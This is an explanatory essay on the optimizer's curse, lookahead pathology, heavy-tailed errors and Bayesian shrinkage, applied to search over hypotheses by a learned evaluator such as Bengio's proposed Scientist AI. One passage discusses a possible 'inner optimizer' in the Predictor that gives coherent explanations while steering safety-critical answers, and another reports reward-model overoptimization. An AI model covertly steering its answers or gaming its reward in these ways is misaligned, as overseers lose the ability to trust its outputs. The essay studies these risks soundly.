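# The optimizer's curse and lookahead pathology in search guided by a learned evaluator

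## Searching for hypotheses with a learned plausibility score

When a computer program cannot examine every possible answer to a question, it searches by generating some candidates, estimating how good each one is, and keeping the one with the highest estimate. Suppose a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers (its weights), is used to diagnose why a factory machine has lost pressure. The machine has thirty parts, each either working or broken, so there are more than a billion combinations, too many to check. The network tries a thousand, scores each for plausibility given the inspection log, and reports the one with the highest score.

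The scores contain errors, and picking the highest one tends to favor hypotheses that are overrated. In decision analysis, the optimizer's curse is the tendency of the winning option's estimate to be too high, even when the estimates are right on average. In the study of game-playing programs, lookahead pathology occurs when a program makes worse decisions as it searches deeper. Both concern choices among actions or moves, so it is less obvious what they imply for a network that chooses among explanations by its own plausibility score.

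### Hypotheses, scores and errors

A hypothesis h is a statement, or a set of statements, that might explain some data D. Its prior p(h) is its probability before the data come in. Its likelihood p(D | h) is the probability of seeing exactly these data if h is true. The posterior p(h | D) is the probability of h once the data have come in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

p(h | D) = p(h) × p(D | h) / p(D)

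The denominator p(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Suppose only two parts of the machine could fail, a pump and a valve, and that they fail independently. The prior fault probability is 0.10 for the pump and 0.05 for the valve. The only data is the loss of pressure. The following calculation uses made-up likelihoods.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
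|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part broken | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.0171 | 0.12 |
| Pump alone | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.0760 | 0.55 |
| Valve alone | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.0405 | 0.29 |
| Both broken | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 0.04 |

An evaluator is any rule, hand-made or learned, that estimates the value of an option, such as a game position or a hypothesis. In a search over n candidates, candidate i has a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ. Its score error is Vᵢ − μᵢ, which is positive when the evaluator overrates it. When the candidates are hypotheses, the evaluator is the network's plausibility score, and μᵢ is the exact posterior probability (or its logarithm, which gives the same ranking). A false hypothesis can therefore have a high μᵢ when the data are few or misleading.

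### Why networks approximate the posterior

The table needed four products and one sum. Each further part doubles the number of rows, and hypotheses in ordinary language have no finite table. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with wet grass. It is easy to give the probability that the grass is wet if it is raining, but much harder to give the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet, because that requires summing over all the other kinds of weather and over causes that nobody mentioned, such as a sprinkler.

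A search for only the best hypothesis can rank candidates by prior times likelihood, because the denominator p(D) is the same for all of them. But in a rich model the likelihood contains its own sum, over everything the hypothesis leaves unstated, and Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate it with the same kind of approximate network. They expect the estimate to tend to be too low for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. On their account, this is why a system with limited computing power would come to trust the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics for large molecules.

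An older way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves among the hypotheses, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Its samples become exact in the long run, but *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on fitting a model of human decisions, points out that it starts from scratch with each new data set. This can make it impractical when there are many data sets. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide.

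Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance by training one inference network to use on many data sets. A program repeatedly draws a hypothesis h from the prior, simulates data D that h would produce, and stores the pair. The network takes only the data as input and returns a distribution q(h | D) over hypotheses. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of −log q(h | D) over the stored pairs.

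Training does not require computing an exact posterior. Among the stored pairs that share a data set, the simulation produces hypotheses in the proportions of the posterior, and the average penalty is lowest when q matches those proportions. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the same goal as minimizing, across simulated data sets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a trained network of this kind often needs only milliseconds for a new case. For single best estimates, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues say a speedup of at least a hundredfold is typical.

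Searching with such a network is risky because training controls only its average penalty, which can be low even when the network makes a large error on a hypothesis that the simulator rarely produced. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the approximation holds only for the range of cases that the training simulator covers. *Divide-and-Conquer* adds that networks also absorb incidental features of their training data, such as the size of the data sets, and generalize poorly beyond them. These limits can be loosened. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network to handle varying priors, likelihoods and numbers of observations, and found that its answers could be made more accurate by an optional round of importance sampling at run time, which reweights the network's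 guesses. This extra computation corrects the approximate posterior, whereas a search for the top score uses the estimates uncorrected.

### The Scientist AI

These questions matter in practice for Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The 2025 version has a world model, which generates theories weighted by their posterior probability, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design mathematically and builds it around a network called the Predictor.

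The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the statement's posterior probability given the context and a fixed set of training records. The records distinguish what someone measured or proved from what someone said, so a claim that the Earth is flat is recorded only as something a person said. The training objective is zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues treat this posterior as an ideal that is generally intractable. A real Predictor approximates it as closely as the available computation allows, and the remaining difference is score error. Even the exact posterior can be wrong about the world, either because there is too little data or because the model's assumptions don't match the process that produced the data, which is called misspecification.

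A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are claims that would help answer the query but whose truth can't be determined from the records. For a mathematical conjecture, a latent statement might be a proof sketch. The Predictor can answer the query in one step. Alternatively, the Explainer can sample several small sets of latent statements, which the Predictor then evaluates, and the system returns the average of the resulting answers.

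The system therefore keeps more than the best-scoring explanation, which is a sound choice when its evaluator is imperfect. The 2025 paper warns that optimizing against an overconfident world model can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model, and it proposes averaging over hypotheses as the remedy. In *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical outline of the design, the system likewise averages across two theories when they fit all past observations equally well. An overrated hypothesis still gets too much weight in the average, but the other hypotheses also affect the answer.

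All of this is still a plan. Fornasiere and colleagues call the work "currently underway". The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The paper also sets requirements for preparing the data, but it doesn't supply a completed algorithm.

There are, however, measurements of score error in existing language models, which have had no such training. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records, among them inspection logs that pointed to one of three faults, and asked for probabilities whose exact values he could compute. Each model gave the probability of an event X directly. In separate calls it gave the probability of each hidden cause z, and the probability of X given each cause. The law of total probability requires the two routes to agree:

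P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over the causes z

In the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the routes differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Errors against the true probability were larger. Potash measured them in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the average error ranged from 0.34 for the most accurate model to 0.73 for the least accurate. For a probability near one half, that is roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

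The unevenness of these errors matters more for search than their average size, because an evaluator that overrated every candidate by the same amount would still rank them perfectly. Potash found that errors clustered. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mean error was 0.41 where the two routes nearly agreed and 1.68 where they differed widely. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. In four of the seven models, inconsistencies also persisted when he reworded the question, so asking such a model again and averaging the replies would not remove them.

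### Search in the code and search in the weights

A programmer can write a search into the code around a network. Bengio and colleagues suggest in 2025 that their inference machine could use extra computation at run time, and compare this to the tree search in AlphaGo, which examined possible continuations before each move in Go. They build on generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates with probability proportional to a score. They mention that changing the "temperature", which controls how strongly high scores dominate, can help turn such a network into an approximate optimizer. A system that samples hypotheses may therefore need little change to search for the best one.

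Explicit search of this kind already works very well where candidates are very easy to verify, as in mathematics and program search. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that systems in these fields have tightened the known bounds on decades-old open problems by generating many candidates and scoring each one. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and they settle only part of the question. A quick, reliable check exposes an overrated candidate at once. Without one, the search has to rely more on its estimated scores, so errors in those scores affect the outcome more. Even then, the programmer of an explicit search knows n, can record every score, and can replace "keep the best" with an average.

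A trained network might also run an internal search that nobody wrote. Within its layers, it would form several candidate explanations, compare them by some internal quantity that works as a plausibility score, and base its answer on the highest-scoring one. Training might favor this shortcut because, when one hypothesis holds most of the posterior probability, a network with limited computation can get a good result by finding that hypothesis and ignoring the others. But n would be unknown, the scores would not be recorded, and there would be no line of code in which to replace the maximum with an average. The Explainer's averaging would not help either if each answer in the average already came from an internal search.

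This is possible for the Scientist AI but has not been observed. Bengio and colleagues (2026) discuss a related possibility as a remaining concern about their safety argument. An "inner optimizer" in the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering safety-critical answers. An internal search for plausible hypotheses could go wrong without any aim of steering answers, simply because its score is imperfect.

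### Two questions about the winner

Searching longer reduces the risk of missing a more probable theory. Bengio and colleagues picture the theories as a landscape in which altitude is probability, explored by someone who can barely see and carries only an altimeter. Until this person has visited every spot, there may still be a higher mountain somewhere. But if the altimeter is faulty, each new spot is also another chance of getting a reading that is far too high.

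Let k be the candidate with the highest estimate among the n. As a forecast, the winning score is too high if Vₖ − μₖ is positive on average. More search makes the choice worse if the average of μₖ falls as n grows or as the search follows each hypothesis through more steps. Either problem can occur without the other.

In the two-part machine, the exact posteriors are 0.55 for the pump alone and 0.29 for the valve alone. If the network scores the pump at 0.65, the valve at 0.30, and the other two hypotheses exactly, it correctly picks the pump but overstates its probability by 0.10. If it instead scores the pump at 0.25 and the valve at 0.29, with the other two still exact, it wrongly picks the valve. The valve's score is exact, but the network underestimated the pump.

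## Why the top-scored option is usually overestimated

An evaluator whose estimates are right on average still tends to overrate the option it scores highest. Companies bidding for oil leases were among the first to notice this. The oil under a stretch of seabed is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company has to estimate how much there is, and the highest bid tends to come from a company that has overestimated it. Economists now call this the winner's curse. In *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) connected it to the low returns that oil companies had earned year after year on offshore leases.

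Suppose a lease is worth $10 million, and ten companies estimate its value independently. Each estimate is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $2 million. The highest of the ten estimates averages about $13.1 million. If every company bids its full estimate, the winner loses about $3 million on average, so a careful bidder offers less than its estimate.

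A single organization has a similar problem when it compares many of its own projects. *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (Brown, 1974) discussed the problem in business investment. *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) covered the difference between what a decision maker expects and what happens. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where they proved the general result and argued that their own field, decision analysis, had not understood it well.

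### The theorem and its proof

Smith and Winkler consider a decision maker with n options. The true value μᵢ of option i is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The estimate Vᵢ comes from a more limited analysis, such as a $50,000 consulting study. The estimates are unbiased, which means that each Vᵢ would average to μᵢ if the analysis were repeated many times with the true values held fixed.

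As before, k is the option with the highest estimate. Let m be the option that is truly best. The expected disappointment is E[Vₖ − μₖ], where E stands for the average over repetitions. The theorem states that it is never negative:

1. Vₖ ≥ Vₘ, because k has the highest estimate.
2. Therefore E[Vₖ] ≥ E[Vₘ].
3. E[Vₘ] = μₘ, because the estimates are unbiased.
4. μₘ ≥ μₖ whichever option wins, because m is truly best. So E[Vₖ] ≥ μₘ ≥ E[μₖ].

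The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or their distribution to have a particular shape. Expected disappointment is positive unless the truly best option always has the highest estimate or ties for it.

Unbiased estimates can produce a biased result because the top-scored option, k, is not the same in every repetition. It may be option 4 in one repetition and option 17 in another, and each tends to win when its error is large and positive. Option 4's estimate is right on average over all repetitions, but too high on average over the ones it wins.

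In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) describe the same bias in decisions fitted to data. For example, an investor who picks the portfolio that would have done best in a sample of past returns should expect it to do worse in the future. They derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. They also relate it to overfitting, where a model matches accidental features of its training data.

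### How the overestimate grows with the number of options

The effect is easiest to calculate when all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scored option is then overestimated, on average, by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of options. Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten options, and the same calculation works for larger searches.

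| Number of options n | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

If the noise has a different standard deviation, the disappointment is multiplied by that amount. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution behind these figures. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, the probability that all n do is F(v)ⁿ. A single standard normal error stays below 3 with probability 0.99865, but the probability that a thousand all do is only 0.26. A search over a thousand equally good options will therefore usually end with one that the evaluator overrates by more than three standard deviations.

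The last column of the table is an upper limit, and a short argument shows why. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[max Vᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t × max Vᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t × Vᵢ)] = n × exp(t²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality again. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Vᵢ] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). So with normal errors, the overestimate grows very slowly with the number of options. Going from a thousand to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

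The overestimate is smaller when the options share errors. Two plans for developing the same oil field might both rely on one estimate of how much oil is there, and a mistake in that estimate would raise or lower both scores together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of which the evaluator is equally likely to score too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's average overestimate is half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, the overestimate averages zero. If they always have opposite signs, the winner's score is always too high.

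### Options with different true values

When all the options are equally good, misleading scores can't lead to a wrong choice. Smith and Winkler also studied options that differ, using three with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and again independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows some of the figures from their 2007 correction, because a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment figures they published in 2006 too low.

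| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Expected disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than in the printed figures. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The printed figures are still in circulation, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

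The figures in the wrong column match the average of Vₖ − μₘ, the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option rather than the winner's own true value. The two columns therefore differ by the average of μₘ − μₖ, the value lost by not picking the best option. At a separation of 1.0, that loss averages 0.32.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, write this relationship as an identity. They study experiments in which a company tries several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopts the one with the best average result. In the notation used here, their identity is:

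Vₖ − μₖ = (Vₖ − μₘ) + (μₘ − μₖ)

The left-hand side is the forecast error for the top-scored option. The last term is the regret, which is the value lost through the choice and depends only on which option is chosen.

A search over 100 candidates shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose their true values come from a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator adds independent standard normal noise. The estimates then have a variance of 2, so the highest of them averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.5. High estimates are partly merit and partly luck. If τ is the standard deviation of the true values, σ that of the noise, and the true values average zero, then

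E[μᵢ | Vᵢ] = Vᵢ × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ and σ are equal, so the winner is worth half its estimate on average, about 1.8. The estimate of 3.5 is badly wrong as a forecast. But a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and one worth 1.8 is better than about 96% of the others. The best of the hundred candidates is worth about 2.5 on average, so the regret is only about 0.7.

Searching longer makes the forecast worse and the choice better:

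| Candidates | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Halving every estimate, a simple form of shrinkage, would correct the forecast without changing the ranking. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He argues that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, and that the curse is in the naive estimate of their results. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues likewise recommend uncorrected averages for keeping regret low, at every effect size where the choice of method made a difference. These averages use all the data to find the best option, whereas some corrections set part of it aside.

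A bad forecast can still lead to a bad decision if someone compares it with a figure from outside the search. Suppose that adopting the winner in the search over 100 candidates costs 2.5. Based on the estimate of 3.5, the profit would be 1, but the winner is worth only 1.8 on average, so adopting it loses an average of 0.7. An oil company that bids its full estimate makes a similar mistake, because it commits to a price based on a number that is probably too high. Berman and colleagues discuss companies that already have a well-tested version and need to know how much better the new one is, because switching costs money.

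### Unequal noise

In the search over 100 candidates, the evaluator was equally noisy about all of them. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) shows that picking the top-scored option is the best possible policy if the true values are independent draws from one distribution and the noise is normal with the same standard deviation for every option. Under those conditions, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. If some options have noisier estimates than others, picking the top score can be a very poor policy.

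A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, five of the nine were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

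Adding more noisy boxes makes the mistake more likely, because each one adds another chance of a large error without adding any value. A single noisy box has a 26% chance of a label above 50, but with nine, the chance that at least one label is above 50 is 94%.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how many times more reward a chooser could get by ignoring noisy boxes than by taking the highest label. In their construction, roughly log n of the n boxes have very noisy labels, and the rest have exact ones. The highest label almost always belongs to a noisy box, which is worth at most a small multiple of the average box. Ignoring the noisy boxes would get close to the best reward available, and for some distributions of rewards, this advantage keeps growing with n. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each box's noise can also leave an unlimited gap. Discarding the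 noisiest boxes and taking the highest label among the rest does work in their model, provided that enough boxes have little noise. The cutoff is random because the chooser isn't assumed to know how the rewards are distributed.

Even when all the estimates are equally noisy, a higher score can indicate a worse option, depending on how the errors are distributed. In another of their examples, each true value is −1 or +1 and each error is −10 or +10, all with equal probability. An estimate of 9 can only come from a true value of −1 and an error of +10, while an estimate of −9 can only come from a true value of +1 and an error of −10, so the option with the higher score is worse.

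### Systematic bias

Averaging repeated scores from the evaluator reduces noise but not systematic bias. If that bias favors bad candidates, the search may choose one of them.

A longer search can improve the result at first and then make it worse than a random pick. Suppose that in the earlier example, with standard normal true values and standard normal noise, one in a thousand candidates is defective. A defective candidate is worth −1, but the evaluator mistakenly adds 10 points to its score. The mistake adds only 0.01 to the average score, so an overall test of accuracy could easily miss it. In a search over 10 candidates, a defective one is almost never present, and the winner is worth about 1.07 on average. With 100 candidates, the average rises to about 1.5. With 1,000, a defective candidate is present 63% of the time and nearly always wins when present, which lowers the average to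 about 0.2. With 10,000, the winner is almost certainly defective and worth −1.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a similar failure caused by a single wrong number. The paper simulates an algorithm that recommends content to a user and has one adjustable setting. The evaluator calculated the user's satisfaction with the right formula, but it used too low a value for how strongly the user's tastes would drift toward content already seen. Over 100,000 randomly drawn settings, estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest estimate was 61,099, but the true satisfaction at that setting was 986. The best setting in the sample had a true satisfaction of 56,539.

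Standard checks on a model may not reveal such a problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a regression model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst uses separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The model is still misspecified, and the treatment it recommends has a large predicted benefit but no true benefit. This happens because the model's accuracy is an average over the treatments in the data, while the optimization moves to a region where the model performs much worse.

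### Light and heavy tails

The limit of √(2 ln n) holds because large normal errors are extremely rare. Among normal errors above 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1% are also above 5. If the probability of an error larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 exceed 5, and about half of those above 40 exceed 50. Distributions whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential, as this one's does, are called heavy-tailed.

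The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains how the distribution of errors affects what kind of candidate wins. If true values and errors are both normal, a candidate with an extraordinarily high score is most likely fairly good with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either would be far rarer. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the candidate is most likely ordinary with one enormous error.

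Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both cases. They suppose that an optimizer accepts only candidates whose score is above a threshold t. Raising t is similar to searching longer, since the best of n candidates passes a threshold that only about one in n can pass. The errors must be independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is thinner by more than a factor of t, then

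E[μ | V ≥ t] → E[μ] as t → ∞

In the limit, the selected candidate is worth no more than a random one, provided the errors also meet a mild regularity condition. But if the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidate grows without bound as t rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated what happens before that limit. They spread the true values evenly between 0 and 1 and gave the errors a standard deviation 1/256 as large as that of the true values, so the correlation between estimate and truth was above 0.9999. With exponential errors, stricter selection raised the average true value until it reached a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors that followed a power law, the average rose, then dropped sharply, and then returned to its value without selection. They suggest that, with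 heavy-tailed errors, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Heavy-tailed errors are much less of a problem when the true values have even heavier tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the highest scores then go mostly to candidates that really are exceptional, and that the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

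Selecting for a high score can give a worse expected result than picking at random, but only if the errors depend on the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter in this case, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

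Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator adds normal noise to the scores of candidates with true values between −1 and 1 but scores all others exactly. A very high score then almost always belongs to a candidate inside that range, because an error large enough to produce it is much more common than a true value that high. They say the average true value approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit is 1, because candidates near the top of the range are still more likely to get very high scores. With either limit, further search eventually stops helping.

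Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the scores from two reward models, networks that learn to predict how people would rate a text. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails, but the result for the same model on 30,000 random strings was less clear. The tails of the errors could differ from those of the scores, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers the true quality of the texts, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that produce a large positive error may also make a text worse.

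## Correcting a score for the selection it went through

In the search over 100 candidates, halving the winner's estimate of 3.5 gave the right forecast of 1.8. The factor of one half comes from a general formula that also handles options with unequal noise, where it can change which option wins. Smith and Winkler recommend using this formula to correct for the optimizer's curse, by computing a posterior mean for every option and choosing by those means instead of the raw estimates.

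### The posterior mean

Suppose that the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ. This distribution is the prior, and it describes how much options of this kind tend to be worth. (In a search over hypotheses, it would describe how widely the candidates differ in plausibility, so it isn't the same thing as the prior p(h) of a single hypothesis.) The evaluator adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given an estimate V, is proportional to

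exp(−(μ − μ₀)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean lies where the density peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − μ₀)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

E[μ | V] = μ₀ + w(V − μ₀), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the total variance. A nearly exact estimate has a weight close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to the prior mean. Unlike a penalty for noise, shrinkage raises estimates that lie below the prior mean. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formula at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that did well in experiments and then need to know their true effects.

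### Why no disappointment remains

Let Mᵢ be the posterior mean of option i given all the estimates, and let k now be the option with the highest posterior mean. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that Mₖ is right on average:

E[Mₖ − μₖ] = E[ E[Mₖ − μₖ | estimates] ] = E[Mₖ − Mₖ] = 0

The first step splits the average into an inner average over all the true values that could lie behind one set of estimates and an outer average over sets of estimates. Within the inner average, the estimates are fixed, so k and Mₖ are fixed too, and the mean of μₖ is Mₖ by definition. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so the result holds for any number of them.

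The same reasoning shows that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, k, maximizes the expected true value of the choice. If another rule picks option j from the same estimates, then E[μₖ] − E[μⱼ] = E[Mₖ − Mⱼ], which can't be negative because Mₖ is always at least as large as Mⱼ.

Some Bayesians conclude that selection never calls for further adjustment, a view that Mudd and colleagues trace to a 1994 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Mudd and colleagues accept this view when a company tests many different product changes and launches the winners, but not when it tests one change many times and estimates the effect from only the experiments that went well. A search program would make the same mistake if it scored one candidate ten times and kept only the highest score. If true values and noise are both standard normal, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 too high on average.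 Halving it, which would be the right correction for a single score, still leaves an average overestimate of 0.77. The program should instead average all ten scores and then shrink the average.

### When the ranking changes

Shrinkage keeps the ranking when every option has the same weight w, but with unequal noise it can reverse the order. Take a standard normal prior and two options:

| Option | Estimate | Noise σ | Weight w | Posterior mean |
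|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Option A has twice the estimate of option B but half the posterior mean. A's estimate would have to exceed 6 for its posterior mean to be higher than B's. The posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/σ²), which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The difference between their true values therefore has a mean of 0.6 in B's favor and a standard deviation of 1. B is the better choice, but the probability that its true value is higher is only about 73%.

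The result depends on the prior. If the true values had a standard deviation above about 1.87 instead of 1, an estimate of 3 would be less surprising, and A would have the higher posterior mean. The same would happen if the prior mean were above 1, because A's estimate moves most of the way to the prior mean.

### The dispute over priors

The main objection to this remedy is that its guarantee holds for any prior, however absurd. The proof averages over true values that follow the assumed prior, so an analyst who believes that prior shouldn't expect to be disappointed but could still be.

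*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* arrives at this objection through a puzzle. With a very wide prior, w is close to 1, so the posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates. How can they be free of a bias that the raw estimates have? The answer is that the bias is small if the true values really do vary that widely. With normal true values and noise, the raw estimate of the winner is too high on average by

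cₙ × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For 100 options and σ = 1, this is 1.77 when τ = 1 but only 0.25 when τ = 10. If the true values vary little and only the analyst's prior is wide, almost all of the disappointment remains. The post expects this to be the usual case, since people who know little about their options tend to choose wide priors.

The following calculation uses the earlier search, in which τ and σ are both 1, and corrects the winner's estimate with three different priors.

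| Assumed τ | Weight w | Corrected estimate, 100 candidates | Corrected estimate, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.19 | 4.90 |

The winner's true value averages 1.77 in the search of 100 candidates and 2.72 in the search of 10,000. With the wide prior, the remaining overestimate is 1.42 in the smaller search and 2.18 in the larger one, so it again depends on the number of candidates. All three priors pick the same candidate here because the noise is equal. When the noise is unequal, as in the example of A and B, a wrong prior can also lead to a wrong choice.

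Even if a wrong prior is an ordinary mistake, as a defender of the Bayesian remedy can argue, the analyst needs some evidence to find a better one.

### Learning the prior from the options

The options can provide that evidence. If each estimate is a true value plus independent noise, the estimates have a mean of μ₀ and a variance of τ² + σ². An analyst who knows σ can therefore estimate μ₀ by averaging the estimates, and τ² by subtracting σ² from their observed variance. In the search over 100 candidates, the estimates have a variance of about 2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves about 1, the correct value of τ². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes.

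Smith and Winkler use a related method, a hierarchical model, which puts a second prior on the unknown mean μ₀. The posterior means shrink toward a weighted average of the analyst's initial guess at μ₀ and the mean of all the estimates. If the guess has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 estimates, each with a variance of 2, gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2/100), or about 98%, which leaves about 2% for the guess.

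Gelman had the same idea independently. In *The optimizer's curse*, he looks back at a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, which also uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options with different amounts of uncertainty. Gelman, Rogard and Lu consider many separate choices between two options and ask what the whole set of decisions is worth. Averaging over many choices doesn't cancel the bias, because every winner tends to be overestimated, but having many choices provides more data for learning the prior.

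More candidates have the same benefit in a single search. They make the winner's raw estimate worse, but they also make it easier to measure how much the estimates vary. With 100 candidates, the estimate of τ² is typically off by about 0.28, which puts the weight w between about 0.42 and 0.56. With 10 candidates, the typical error is 0.94, which puts w between about 0.06 and 0.66.

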